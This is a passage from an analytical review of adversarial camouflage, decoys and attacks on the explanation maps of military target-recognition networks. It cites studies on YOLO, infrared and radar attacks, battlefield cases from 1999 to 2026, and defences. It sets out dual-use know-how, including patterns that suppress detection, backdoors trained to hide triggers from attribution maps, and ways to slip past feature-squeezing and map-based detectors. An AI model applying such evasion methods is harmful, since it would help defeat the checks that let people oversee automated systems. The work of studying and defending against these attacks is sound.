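| **YOLOv8** | 29.2 | 63.2 | 39.7 | 47.3 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| **RT-DETR** | 13.1 | 63.3 | 32.8 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

The pattern raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 31 percentage points in simulation and 13 on the real car. It raised the miss rate of RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, by 50 points in simulation and 2.5 on the real car. The newer YOLO11's miss rate on the real car rose from 4.4 to 7.4 per cent. Two older detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, missed the camouflaged car slightly less often than the plain one. The researchers photographed the plain and camouflaged car about a week apart, so changes in light or camera position could account for differences of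 a few points in either direction.

In the scale-model test, YOLOv5 missed fewer camouflaged models than plain ones, but its precision fell from 97 to 45 per cent because it produced many more false or badly placed detections. Di and colleagues describe these results as intermediate, although the two measures moved in opposite directions. The scale-model test did not predict the results on the road well.

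They suggest several causes for the weaker effect. The pattern came from an earlier project and was designed for a car of another shape, so they had to stretch and cut it to fit, and printing and daylight changed its colours. The windows, wheels and headlights also stayed uncovered and gave the detectors something to recognise. The test can't show how much each cause contributed. A pattern designed for this car might have done better.

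Light and viewing angle also affected detection. In the evening, YOLOv5 missed 7.6 per cent of the camouflaged cars, compared with 17 per cent in daylight, perhaps because the camera no longer picked up the fine texture. Seen from a drone overhead, the car was given labels such as "snowboard", "cell phone" and "bottle". The patterned roof fills most of that view and hides the wheels. This angle matters most for aerial surveillance, but only 26 pictures came from the drone, and the preprint gives no success rate for them. The study didn't use attribution maps.

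### Range, angle and sensor in military imagery

Military recognisers often have to work at ranges where a vehicle covers few pixels. At the Dutch research organisation TNO, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) studied this in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, using videos of seven military vehicles, a pickup and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle 1,000 to 4,500 metres from visible-light and infrared cameras. The attack was entirely digital. The researchers added a faint pattern to each whole video frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps, to make the detector YOLOv3 find nothing. They assume the attacker knows the detector's weights and can get into the camera or its data link.

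They built one pattern from daytime infrared video at 1,500 metres and applied it at the other distances. They measured the detector's performance with mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses objects or raises false alarms. The score dropped from 0.86 to 0.09 at 1,000 metres and from 0.69 to 0.15 at 2,500 metres. The average reduction across the seven distances was 88.6 per cent. The abstract gives a median above 95 per cent, but the median of the published figures for these distances is 90. At 4,500 metres, the reduction was 100 per cent, which means little because the score without an attack was only 0.10. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

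This result doesn't show that painted camouflage would work at long range, because the digital pattern covered the whole frame at full strength whether the vehicle was one kilometre away or four. A pattern painted on the vehicle would appear smaller as the vehicle got farther away, and beyond some distance the camera would blur its details.

Changing the sensor had a much larger effect than changing the range. The next table gives the average reduction, in per cent, when van Lier and colleagues built a pattern on two vehicles for one type of video and applied it to another type.

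| Pattern built for | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Infrared, day** | 97 | 39 | 29 |
| **Infrared, night** | 42 | 87 | 18 |
| **Visible light** | 7 | 2 | 75 |

Each type of video had its own trained detector, so the losses come from changing both the network and the sensor. Even so, an enemy who prepared for a visible-light camera would have gained almost nothing against the infrared cameras. Paint would also be harder to use against a thermal camera, which records heat and may barely distinguish two colours.

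The TNO researchers didn't compute attribution maps. If an attack of this type succeeds, the detector finds no vehicle, so the software has no detection or attribution map to show the operator. Digital Shield's triggers left a similar gap.

Other military studies have looked at damaged or badly placed patterns. Løkken, Brattli and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, degraded their patches and found that they fooled the classifier less as the damage increased. Including such damage in the design process seemed to help. *Evaluation of dual attribute adversarial camouflage and counter-AI reconnaissance methods* (2023) argues that most evaluations edit photographs so that the pattern faces the camera in the best possible position. It proposes varying the distance and viewing angle, then plotting the area from which the pattern still works. A commander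 could use the plot to judge whether a drone is likely to approach from a direction where the camouflage fails.

Results for aerial views vary with how much freedom the designer has. den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) report that a patch can prevent detection of a large military asset while covering only a small part of it, and they call patches a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) puts stricter limits on the patterns and shape changes allowed on a vehicle seen from above. Its tests use computer-generated images instead of real vehicles. Changes that would be easier to make in practice tend to be less effective.

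### Explanation maps as a guide for camouflage

Military camouflage designers can use explainers too. Schwegmann (2022), in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, proposes using LIME or Grad-CAM to find the features by which a network recognises a vehicle, since a person might not think to hide them. He then uses the same explainers to judge how well a camouflage measure works. He combines this with existing tests on human observers, because a pattern that confuses software may be conspicuous to a person.

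In *Counter AI methods against visual reconnaissance*, Schwegmann and Hübner (2024) again recommend using explainers to choose which key features to camouflage. They also discuss dual attribute adversarial camouflage, which uses calculated patterns to push a classifier towards a wrong label or to suppress the right one. In *Developing dual attribute adversarial camouflage patterns for counter-AI reconnaissance* (Hübner and Schwegmann, 2024), they try to make such patterns work against several networks at once while still camouflaging against human observers.

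In this work the designer uses the map to decide what to cover, so the map needs to be faithful. A map that highlighted the outline of a launcher regardless of what the network used would lead the designer to cover the wrong parts. Better explainers can therefore help an enemy hide as well as help an operator check the network. The enemy still needs a recogniser similar to the one on the drone, and covering one feature may lead the network to rely on another.

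A designer who hides features wants the correct label to disappear. The explanation map that comes with the new label is a by-product and doesn't need to be convincing.

### Reflectors against radar

A synthetic aperture radar image doesn't record colour, so an enemy has to change how the scene reflects radio waves. The usual tool is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back towards its source and appear as a bright spot. Reflectors are cheap and need no power. They also don't need to look natural, because people tend to depend on software to interpret radar images.

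Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, calculated how reflectors on and around a vehicle would affect a classifier. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker knew which direction the radar signal would come from and could point every reflector straight at it, but SAIPAS drops this assumption. A reflector gives a strong echo over about 90 degrees, so four can cover the full circle. The simulated attack with four reflectors and full knowledge of the classifier had a fooling rate of 69.1 per cent.

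The test used real radar images of vehicles from the MSTAR collection, but the reflectors were simulated. Software computed their echoes and added them to the vehicle's image. This leaves out pulses that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle, and it ignores that a reflector might block part of the vehicle. Any wrong label also counts as a success for the attack, but an enemy would gain little if the classifier merely confused the T-62 with the T-72, two similar tanks in MSTAR.

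Other designs differ in what they change. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) adds calculated reflections to the image of the vehicle and its radar shadow. Lemeire and colleagues, who reviewed this field, object that a shadow region returns no radar signal, so some of these arrangements may be impossible to build. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) simulates false objects beside the vehicle. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) changes only how the vehicle reflects and scatters the pulses. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has yet physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR recogniser, although researchers often call these attacks "physical".

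Radar attacks have also used maps as a design aid so far. Lemeire and colleagues cite two designs that used activation maps, such as Grad-CAM maps, to decide where to place the reflecting material. The attack objectives they describe involve the wrong label and sometimes the size of the change, but never how the map looks. A reflector attack could therefore produce a wrong label with a suspicious map. When the US radar classifier described earlier was wrong, it often relied on the background, and a reflector on the ground beside a tank is part of the background. An officer might notice the bright spot in the map, but finding out would take a test with real reflectors and a working explainer.

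### Controlling the label and the map together

None of these studies used a physical object in front of a real sensor to control both the label and the attribution map of a target-recognition system. Armed forces have reasons to keep such work secret, so its absence from these publications is weak evidence that nobody has tried. But the high success rates of digital attacks on attribution maps have not yet been shown in physical tests on military targets.

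Combining the two aims would probably be harder than the separate results suggest. On VGG19, keeping the patch out of the map lowered its success rate at changing the label from nearly 100 to 78 per cent, and that test did not include printing, dust or distance, which can weaken the patch further. Maps are also sensitive to noise, which would add to the difficulty.

An enemy may also have little reason to try to control the explanation map. A crew that only wants to avoid detection can ignore it. Controlling the map becomes useful when the recogniser reports an object and someone checks the explanation. Even then, an enemy who wants the recogniser to report a target that isn't there may find it easier to build a decoy with the right visible features than to calculate a pattern that fakes them.

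## Decoys that receive a correct explanation, and the battlefield record

An attribution map shows which parts of an image raised a recogniser's score for "tank", but the operator needs to know whether the object is a tank. Suppose an army bolts a plywood turret and a length of drainpipe to a scrapped tractor. A recogniser that has learned to respond to turrets and long barrels scores this decoy highly, and the map colours the turret and drainpipe red. The map is faithful and plausible, but the label is wrong.

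### Why a more faithful map would not help

An explainer gets its information about the object in the field only from the image the classifier receives. If a decoy and a real tank produced identical images, the classifier would give them identical scores, and any given explainer would produce the same map for both, apart from small random differences in methods that draw samples, such as LIME. Improving the explainer could not make it possible to tell the two apart from those images.

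Real decoys usually differ from tanks in some detail, such as sagging rubber or painted wheels that don't stand out from the hull. A map can show such a difference only if the network uses it. A network trained to tell tanks from trucks, cars and barns is unlikely to learn how rubber sags, because that doesn't help separate those classes. Even if the network has learned that some detail counts against "tank", a Grad-CAM map won't show it, because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Integrated gradients and SHAP keep negative values, so an interface that displayed them could mark the suspicious part.

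A map might still help by directing the operator's attention. Someone who sees the barrel marked in red could zoom in and notice that it is a drainpipe. The new information would then come from the closer look, and an operator who knows what a tank looks like would probably have inspected the barrel anyway.

### How armies design decoys

Military manuals described what makes a decoy convincing long before neural networks were used to select targets. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, summarises US doctrine, which defines a decoy as an imitation of a person, object or phenomenon meant to deceive the enemy's surveillance devices or mislead the enemy's evaluation. According to a 1999 US Army field manual, a decoy's success depends on its fidelity, placement and cost.

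Fidelity means the decoy copies the real object's appearance and, ideally, its heat and radar echo. It has to be conspicuous enough for the enemy to find, but not so conspicuous that it raises suspicion. Placement means putting the decoy where the real object would stand in wartime. Robitaille cites the inflatable bridges in Kosovo, some of which the Serbian army set up in places without roads. Both rules also help a decoy pass an explanation check, because a faithful copy attracts attribution to the right parts of the object and good placement gives it the right background.

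A decoy should cost less than the equipment it imitates and take less effort to set up than the enemy puts into finding or destroying it. Robitaille puts conventional decoys at €30,000 to €150,000 each, far less than an air-defence system but far more than a small attack drone. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, cites a Ukrainian commander's figure of $400 for a mass-produced drone without its special sensor and explosive. An inflatable tank at $10,000 would cost 25 times as much as the drone it attracted. The author argues that the tank may still be worth the money if it protects something valuable or lets real troops move freely. He served in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

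Evidence that decoys work against trained observers is older and rather vague. Robitaille quotes the 1999 manual, which reports that in American studies of the 1980s and 1990s camouflage, concealment and decoys together "greatly reduced correct target attacks". He also repeats a Chinese army claim that decoys can raise the survival of forces by up to 40 per cent. He doesn't describe the methods behind either result.

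Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* predicts that poorly designed decoys will lose value as software learns to detect their inconsistencies, while decoys that reproduce the features recognition software uses could become more valuable. Saab sells camouflage nets, so it benefits if armies believe they need new designs. The article relies mainly on Schwegmann, who works at a German research institute. The maps he recommends for choosing which features to hide could also show decoy builders which ones to copy.

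### Whether maps could expose crude decoys

The main counterargument is that many decoys are crude. If the network classified a heap of logs as a tank because of the track marks beside it, the map would highlight the track marks, and the operator could reject the detection. Digital Shield's developers expected this kind of benefit from their maps.

A small calculation shows when an attribution map could expose a decoy. Suppose a tank in the open scores 6, with 3 from the turret, 2 from the tracks and 1 from the barrel. A crude decoy with painted cardboard tracks gets only 0.4 from them, so it scores 4.4. If the software reports only scores above 5, it won't report the decoy, and no map is needed. The decoy can still reach 6 if something else adds the missing 1.6, such as an earth bank like those that shelter tanks in the training images. Attributions from integrated gradients add up to the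 score (taking the baseline's score as zero), so 1.6 out of 6, or 27 per cent, would fall on the earth bank, where an alert operator might notice it.

A real tank can produce the same numbers. If the bank hides its tracks, the turret still contributes 3, the barrel 1, the visible bit of track 0.4 and the bank 1.6. Armies dig their tanks in and cover them with nets and branches, so the targets an operator most wants to find often have odd maps. An operator who rejected every detection that depended on the surroundings would reject many of these tanks.

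Shadows are just as ambiguous. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to attract missiles, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government. A painted aircraft casts no shadow, so an attribution map that is blank where the shadow should be could reveal the decoy, but this wouldn't work for a solid decoy of the right shape, which casts the right shadow. Attribution on a shadow also doesn't mean that a detection is wrong, since the US radar classifier described earlier relied on both the vehicle and its shadow when it was right.

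Explainers might be more useful if engineers trained the network with a separate "decoy" class and computed the map for the difference between the tank and decoy scores. Features that a tank and its copy share would largely cancel out, and the map would highlight what separates them, such as flat wheels or a seam. The engineers would need pictures of the enemy's decoys, and the enemy would try to correct each fault once software began to detect it. The War on the Rocks author expects a new imitation to work only briefly before the other side retrains its software. He calls this a hypothesis because nobody outside the armed forces can observe what their classifiers decide.

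### A worked example with invented numbers

How much a check helps depends on how often decoys pass it compared with real targets. As an invented example, suppose a recogniser reports 100 tanks, of which 60 are real and 40 are decoys, and the map looks plausible for 95 per cent of the real tanks and 93 per cent of the decoys. That gives 57 real tanks and 37.2 decoys with plausible maps, so a plausible map raises the chance that a detection is real from 60 per cent to 57/94.2, or 60.5 per cent.

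Suppose the operator uses a second sensor instead of the map, such as a thermal camera, and accepts objects that are as warm as a tank. This test passes 90 per cent of real tanks and 30 per cent of decoys. If the enemy puts heat sources in the decoys, 80 per cent of them pass.

| Check | Real tanks that pass | Decoys that pass | Chance that an object that passes is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 60 | 40 | 60% |
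| **Plausible map** | 57 | 37.2 | 60.5% |
| **Second sensor, cold decoys** | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| **Second sensor, heated decoys** | 54 | 32 | 63% |

The second sensor rejects more real tanks than the map does (six instead of three) but is still far more useful against cold decoys. Using both checks would raise the chance that a detection is real only from 81.8 to 82.1 per cent, assuming their errors are independent. An implausible map is also of little use to the operator in this example. It appears for 3 real tanks and 2.8 decoys, so a detection with such a map still has a 52 per cent chance of being real.

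Checking the map would be more useful only if fewer decoys received plausible maps. If only half of the 40 decoys did, the chance that an object with a plausible map is a genuine target would rise to 57/77, or 74 per cent. Measuring how often decoys receive plausible maps would take a trial with real decoys, a real recogniser and people judging the maps. No author who predicts that software will expose crude decoys reports such a trial.

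An enemy who can't make better decoys may get a similar result by making more of them. If only 20 of the 100 detections were real, the second sensor would pass 18 real tanks and 24 cold decoys, and the chance that a detection it passed was a real tank would be 43 per cent.

#### Decoys for other sensors

Thermal cameras are useful against simple decoys because copying a tank's shape doesn't copy its heat. Robitaille notes that decoys often fail to reproduce the consistent or changing heat pattern of a working vehicle. But manufacturers already sell decoys with heat sources. He describes one from Inflatech that imitates the heat and radar echo of the M270 rocket launcher, although his account draws partly on coverage of the product and includes no test results. He also mentions a 1987 NATO exercise in which a decoy built to fool several kinds of sensor misled a helicopter pilot at 200 metres.

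A decoy can fool radar without looking like the real weapon. Russia sends unarmed foam and plywood drones, the Gerbera and Parodiya, along with its armed ones. Each carries a Luneburg lens, a device that strengthens the radar echo until it resembles that of an armed drone. War on the Rocks cites media reports that such decoys made up half of the drones in attacks on Ukraine, and puts their price below $10,000 each, compared with several hundred thousand dollars or more for a Western interceptor missile. These reports are evidence of large-scale use, but they don't show how many interceptors were fired at the decoys. An attribution map of the radar signal would correctly mark the strong echo for both the decoy and the armed drone.

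Watching an object for longer could reveal that it never moves or that its engine never cools. Robitaille describes robotic decoys that imitate movement, so this check can also fail. But each additional property a decoy imitates makes it more expensive and gives its builder another chance to make a mistake.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Serbian forces in Kosovo for eleven weeks in 1999 and afterwards tried to find out what it had hit. This is the best documented case of an air force checking its claims against evidence on the ground, although pilots found the targets with their eyes and instruments, without recognition software. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) recalls searching through binoculars from more than 10,000 feet and seeing more decoys as the war went on.

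The Serbian army used decoys. NATO's investigators found some, and CBS News (1999) carried an Associated Press report that NATO had lowered its figures because some targets were decoys or the same object hit several times. A later article in The Independent describes a false bridge of polyethylene sheeting 300 metres from a real one, which NATO "destroyed" many times. It also describes fake tanks made of black logs on old lorry wheels, which it says took many more hits than the real ones.

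NATO's own figures give decoys a much smaller part. Its team visited 429 locations and examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. According to The Independent, the results were:

- 26 vehicles destroyed, confirmed on site
- 67 hits that several sources supported
- 19 duplicate reports
- 60 strikes that the team couldn't confirm
- 9 strikes on decoys

NATO withdrew 88 of its 181 claims, only nine of them because of decoys. Across all kinds of vehicles and guns, its assessors counted 25 decoys among 1,955 missions in which pilots had claimed hits, or about 1.3 per cent.

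At least nine strikes hit decoys, and any of the 60 unconfirmed strikes could have hit one too. If the other 93 hits were genuine, decoys took between 9 and 69 of the 162 strikes left after removing duplicates, or between 6 and 43 per cent. Even 69 is fewer than 93, so NATO's count is hard to reconcile with the statement that log tanks took many more hits than real ones.

The figure of 93 is disputed. Haun writes that the Serbian commander admitted to losing 13 tanks and that many people still believe a number close to this. Fisk (1999), in *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, reported that NATO officers counted 250 undamaged tanks leaving Kosovo in the first stage of the withdrawal alone. Under an arms-control agreement, Yugoslavia declared 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later. Both sides had reasons to favour their own figures, and Serbian troops had more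 than a month to remove damaged vehicles before the investigators arrived. Air & Space Forces Magazine, whose publisher is sympathetic to the US Air Force, defends NATO's count in *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* against a magazine story that accused the service of suppressing a less favourable report.

These counts measure tanks lost, not the effect of decoys. A low number of wrecks could mean that pilots bombed decoys, that the Serbs hid their tanks well, or that bombs missed. Measuring the effect of decoys would require knowing how many bombs fell on them and what else those aircraft could have attacked in the same time.

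In 2010 Haun returned to six of the places he had bombed and compared witnesses' memories with his mission reports. They agreed wherever he had seen the target itself. They disagreed only about a metal barn near the village of Viti, where he had inferred that tanks were inside from empty earth banks and the mud tracks leading to the building. This supports the idea that an identification based on a target's surroundings deserves extra suspicion. But it is only one strike, and unexploded bombs kept Haun from visiting the areas where the Serbs had placed many of their decoys.

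### The F-16 replica, January 2026

On 26 January 2026, a drone from the Russian unit Rubicon struck what looked like an F-16 fighter at the Kanatovo airfield in central Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026) puts the airfield about 200 kilometres from the front and reports that some Russians celebrated the loss of a valuable aircraft. The drone's video shows the object was a replica. Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje*, a Croatian report, notes that the air intake was the wrong shape and the wings drooped.

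It is less clear whether the replica deceived its attackers. Rubicon's caption, which Mondo's *Pojavio se snimak na kom ruski dron uništava ukrajinski avion* reproduces, describes the target as a mock-up for training technical staff. The crew may have known this before launch, discovered it on the final approach, or worked it out afterwards. They may also have attacked it to show how far their drones could fly.

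Ukraine's purpose is uncertain too. Charter97's *The AFU Tricked The Russians Into A Trap With F-16s* (2026), which relies on Ukrainian sources, describes a deliberate trap at a disused airfield. UNITED24 Media, which has links to the Ukrainian state, mentions both training and deception. *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video* (Newdick, 2026) leaves open whether the object was a decoy or a teaching aid. The only measured result is that Russia used one drone on the object, and nobody has shown that the drone would otherwise have hit a real F-16.

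The replica's known faults make it a good test of the idea that maps expose crude decoys. A network that classified it as a fighter would probably do so from its overall outline, and a faithful map would mark the wings, nose and tail. The operator would have to notice the drooping wings in the photograph itself. If the network had learned the shape of an F-16's intake, the map might not highlight the replica's intake, but a network that only has to distinguish fighters from airliners and lorries could do so without learning that shape.

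According to Večernji list, Ukraine also has a considerable number of real F-16s that can't fly, which it uses for training and can also use as decoys. A recogniser that labelled one of these "F-16" would be right, and its map would be correct too. An attacker would still waste a drone, because the label doesn't show whether the aircraft can fly. Finding that out takes evidence of activity over time, such as take-offs or newly arrived fuel trucks, which a single image and its map can't provide.

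### Striped trucks, June 2026

In June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military trucks with black and white stripes. The pattern resembles dazzle camouflage, which the British navy used in the First World War to make a ship's speed and course hard to judge. At the time, Ukrainian drones were attacking trucks on supply roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Later photographs showed a swirling pattern.

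The photographs show that Russia used the paint, but its purpose is inferred by outside experts. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy and Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL that the stripes could make trucks look unlike anything in a recogniser's training images. Humphreys added that a person could easily see through the disguise, and that each pattern would work only until the other side retrained its software. The Economist, in an article Infobae published in Spanish, also notes that human operators still fly most combat drones and are hard to fool with stripes.

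No one has published a measurement of the stripes' effect. A useful comparison would need the share of striped trucks and the share of plain trucks that drones hit on the same roads in the same weeks. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL only that both sides were adapting. It told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster, a claim it has an obvious interest in making. The full-size camouflage test described earlier found that even a pattern calculated to fool detectors had modest effects on a real car, but that test used different detectors, and the Russian stripes may not have been calculated.

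Unlike a decoy, dazzle paint is meant to stop software from recognising a real truck. If it succeeds, the operator again has no detection or map to check. The same is true of the old tyres that appeared on the wings of parked Russian aircraft in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Her remarks, as quoted by RFE/RL, include no figures.

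### Mannequins, November 2026

In November 2026, Russian troops placed mannequins in uniforms and helmets on pickup trucks along roads in occupied Ukraine, with imitation machine guns beside them. Published photographs and video show several of these decoy positions, which resemble the mobile teams that shoot at drones. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* relays a report by The Moscow Times, which cites Russian and Ukrainian monitoring channels. The UNN article says the mannequins are likely meant for drones that find targets by computer vision, and that there is no reliable data on how effective the tactic is.

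Other outlets state the same purpose with similar caution. UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026) uses the word "presumably", and TSN's *Росіяни почали виставляти манекени замість військових* presents it as an assumption. TSN relies on the monitoring channel Exilenova+, which UNN also cites, so their agreement adds little evidence.

There is also a simpler explanation, since Russian troops had already used mannequins against drones that people steered by video. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* relays a 2024 report in The Telegraph about uniformed figures in a wood, one of which seemed to hold a rocket launcher. A mannequin that can fool a person watching through a drone's camera does not need to be specially designed to fool software. If a recogniser did label one as a soldier, a faithful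 map would mark the helmet, the uniform or the gun, any of which could be real.

### Explanation maps in the field reports

None of the reports on these cases describes either side using an explanation map. In 1999 there was no recogniser to explain. For the Ukrainian drones of 2026, accounts conflict on whether a person checks the target. Brave1 says that a human always authorises a strike, while Russian military bloggers cited by UNN believe that the newer Hornet-2 drones can identify targets independently. The earlier Hornet reportedly lets an operator choose an object, which software may have flagged, and then attacks it without further steering. An explanation map would naturally be shown when the operator makes that choice, but the reports don't mention one.

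Secrecy could explain the silence, and reporters who work from videos and social media would rarely see an operator's screen. The drone strike on the F-16 replica produced a clear video of the object, but there is no public record of how anyone had identified it.

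## Tests and proofs of defences

Most of the attacks described so far targeted undefended networks and explainers. Researchers have since proposed several defences and tested them in very different ways. Some measured how much an explanation map changes under random noise, which is weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who computes the most damaging change. A harder test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs the attack to get around it.

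### Smoother networks

The curvature bound suggests that a network's gradient map should move less if its score bends less. In their 2020 follow-up, Dombrowski and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the bending, using a small network and CIFAR-10 images. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Softplus units round off the kinks of ReLU. A curvature penalty adds the squared size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to the training loss.

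Computing that penalty exactly would take a separate backward pass for every input value, so they estimate it. They multiply the Hessian by a random vector *v* and square the length of the result. Suppose the Hessian has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), so that its squared size is 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. The vector (1, 1) gives (3, 3), with a squared length of 18, and (1, −1) gives (−1, 1), with a squared length of 2. The average of the two squared lengths is 10, which equals the squared size of the Hessian. Each draw takes about two backward passes, however large the image is.

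They then added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the input range to the test images and compared the gradient maps before and after. The table gives some of their results.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|
| **ReLU, no weight decay** | 85.8 | 0.32 |
| **ReLU, moderate weight decay** | 88.6 | 0.45 |
| **ReLU, strong weight decay** | 86.1 | 0.62 |
| **Softplus, no weight decay** | 85.6 | 0.34 |
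| **The same with a curvature penalty** | 85.6 | 0.84 |
| **The same with a penalty 100 times larger** | 82.4 | 0.94 |

The curvature penalty had by far the largest effect, and at the lower setting it barely reduced accuracy. But the choice of explainer mattered as much as the training. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) already had a correlation of 0.91 on the undefended network. With all three measures combined, the correlation was 0.98 for LRP and 0.73 for the plain gradient.

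Dombrowski and colleagues call the noisy images "adversarially perturbed", but they did not optimise the noise to change the map. This matters because LRP, for example, is very stable under random noise, yet attackers have controlled its maps both by altering images and by retraining networks. The experiment is good evidence that smoothing helps against a noisy sensor. The support for resistance to a deliberate attack comes from the bound, which may be too loose to rule out a harmful change.

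### Training against manipulated explanations

*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests its method, ATEX, against an optimising attacker. ATEX sets requirements only for the network's predictions. The more obvious approach, generating altered copies of each training image and penalising any change in the explanation map, would require second derivatives at every training step and would treat the network's original map, including its noise, as correct.

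For each training image, the program takes a short step along the direction of its map and records the original network's score there. It then steps at right angles to the map and trains a new network to give the same score there. For example, if the map points in the direction (1, 0) and the original network scores 3.1 at (0.52, 0.40), the new network should also score 3.1 at (0.52, 0.43) and (0.52, 0.37). If it does so throughout the neighbourhood, its score has no slope in the second direction, so its gradient must keep pointing along (1, 0).

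Tang and colleagues used 28 by 28 pixel images of digits and clothing. One attack was meant to highlight a randomly placed 5 by 5 pixel square, and the other to suppress the 50 most important pixels. The comparison network had softplus units but no ATEX training. The table gives the percentage of top-ranked pixels that kept their place under the largest changes allowed, 0.08 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

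| Images and attack | With ATEX | Softplus only |
|---|---|---|
| **Clothing, suppress pixels** | 70 | 48 |
| **Clothing, highlight a square** | 67 | 50 |
| **Digits, suppress pixels** | 81 | 68 |
| **Digits, highlight a square** | 77 | 68 |

The improvement is partial, since the attacker still displaced about three in ten of the top pixels on clothing. With the smallest changes, ATEX did slightly worse than softplus alone in one of the four comparisons (70 against 73 per cent). Accuracy on clothing was 88.4 per cent when training covered small changes and about 87 per cent when it covered the largest. These tests do not establish that the method works on large photographs.

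The team that built ADV² wanted a map that moves when an attack changes the label. They worked with RTS, the explainer that uses a second network to draw its masks, and retrained that second network. Their method, adversarial interpretation distillation, adds the term

−‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*A*(*x*))‖₁

to the explainer's training loss, where *g*(*x*) is the map of the original image and *A*(*x*) is the version that ADV² has altered. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the two maps apart. Afterwards, ADV² could no longer produce a map close to the original, while the maps of unaltered images hardly changed. The retrained explainer also reacted more strongly to images that random noise had caused the network to misclassify.

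This defence leaves the false label in place and relies on someone noticing the odd map. It also works only for explainers with their own trainable network, which rules out Grad-CAM and the gradient methods. The explainer is trained to react to attacks that preserve the old map. That training didn't cover attacks that aim for a new map to fit the false label.

### Projecting maps onto real data

Smoothing does little against a supplier who manipulates the network, because the supplier controls the training. Anders and colleagues address that threat by changing the explanation method. Their attack adds misleading gradients in directions in which real images don't vary, so their defence keeps only the part of the explanation map that lies along directions in which real images do vary.

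In their loan example, tax is a fixed share of income, so no two applicants differ in the direction (0, 0.4, −1). Removing that direction undoes the manipulation, because the honest weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the manipulated weights (0.9, 400.1, −1000) both become the same map, about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Gender then accounts for 88 per cent of the total. The same step would expose a supplier who hid a picture in the differences between three identical colour channels.

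For photographs, the program has to estimate the directions. For images of digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues found the training images most similar to the one being examined and fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through them. CIFAR-10 has too few similar images for this, so they trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. They then recorded how the rebuilt image changed when the code changed slightly. This took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. They describe the same task for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

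They also tested an attacker who knew about the projection and retrained the network to put a "42" into the projected map. The projected maps were still much harder to manipulate than ordinary ones, even when the attacker more than doubled the weight on the false map. This is encouraging because few defences in this field have been tested against an attacker who knows about them, although the test used small images of clothing.

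On CIFAR-10, the method used a separately trained autoencoder for each class. In target recognition, the operator doesn't know the true class, so the software would have to choose the autoencoder by the predicted label, which may be wrong. An image of a vehicle in unfamiliar terrain may also lie far from every training image. The projection doesn't change how the network behaves on real images, so a painted trigger would still change the label.

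### Combining explainers

Attacks transfer weakly between explainers, so a system could run several and average their maps. Suppose a patch causes a false label, and three explainers each put 60 per cent of their map on it. An attacker who lowers one explainer's share to 5 per cent still leaves an average of (60 + 60 + 5)/3, or about 42 per cent, on the patch. Dombrowski and colleagues cite Rieger and Hansen, who found that combining explainers can often improve robustness to manipulated images.

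An attacker could respond by targeting all three explainers, which would bring the average down to 5 per cent. The ADV² team raised this objection to an ensemble they had proposed themselves. Attacks that alter the network have already fooled three explainers at once, both in Fang and Choromanska's backdoors and in one network retrained by Anders and colleagues. The ADV² team also pointed out that explainers disagree on ordinary images. A program that flagged every disagreement would therefore raise many false alarms, while a more tolerant one could miss attacks.

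### Detectors built on maps

Detectors such as SentiNet and Februus use an explanation map to find the part of an image that caused the prediction, then examine that part. An attacker who controls the map therefore controls which part gets examined. SentiNet largely failed when Noppel and colleagues tested it against a backdoor trained to keep the map from highlighting the trigger.

Attackers who know about a detector can also weaken one that ignores the map. The ADV² team tested feature squeezing, which simplifies an image by blurring it or reducing the number of brightness levels, then flags the image if the prediction changes much. With blurring, it caught more than 97 per cent of both ADV² images and ordinary adversarial ones. The team then added a term to the attack that kept the predictions for the original and simplified images close together. Detection dropped sharply, and the attacker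 kept almost as much control of the map. The average overlap with the original map went from 0.65 to 0.61 for MASK and from 0.93 to 0.94 for RTS.

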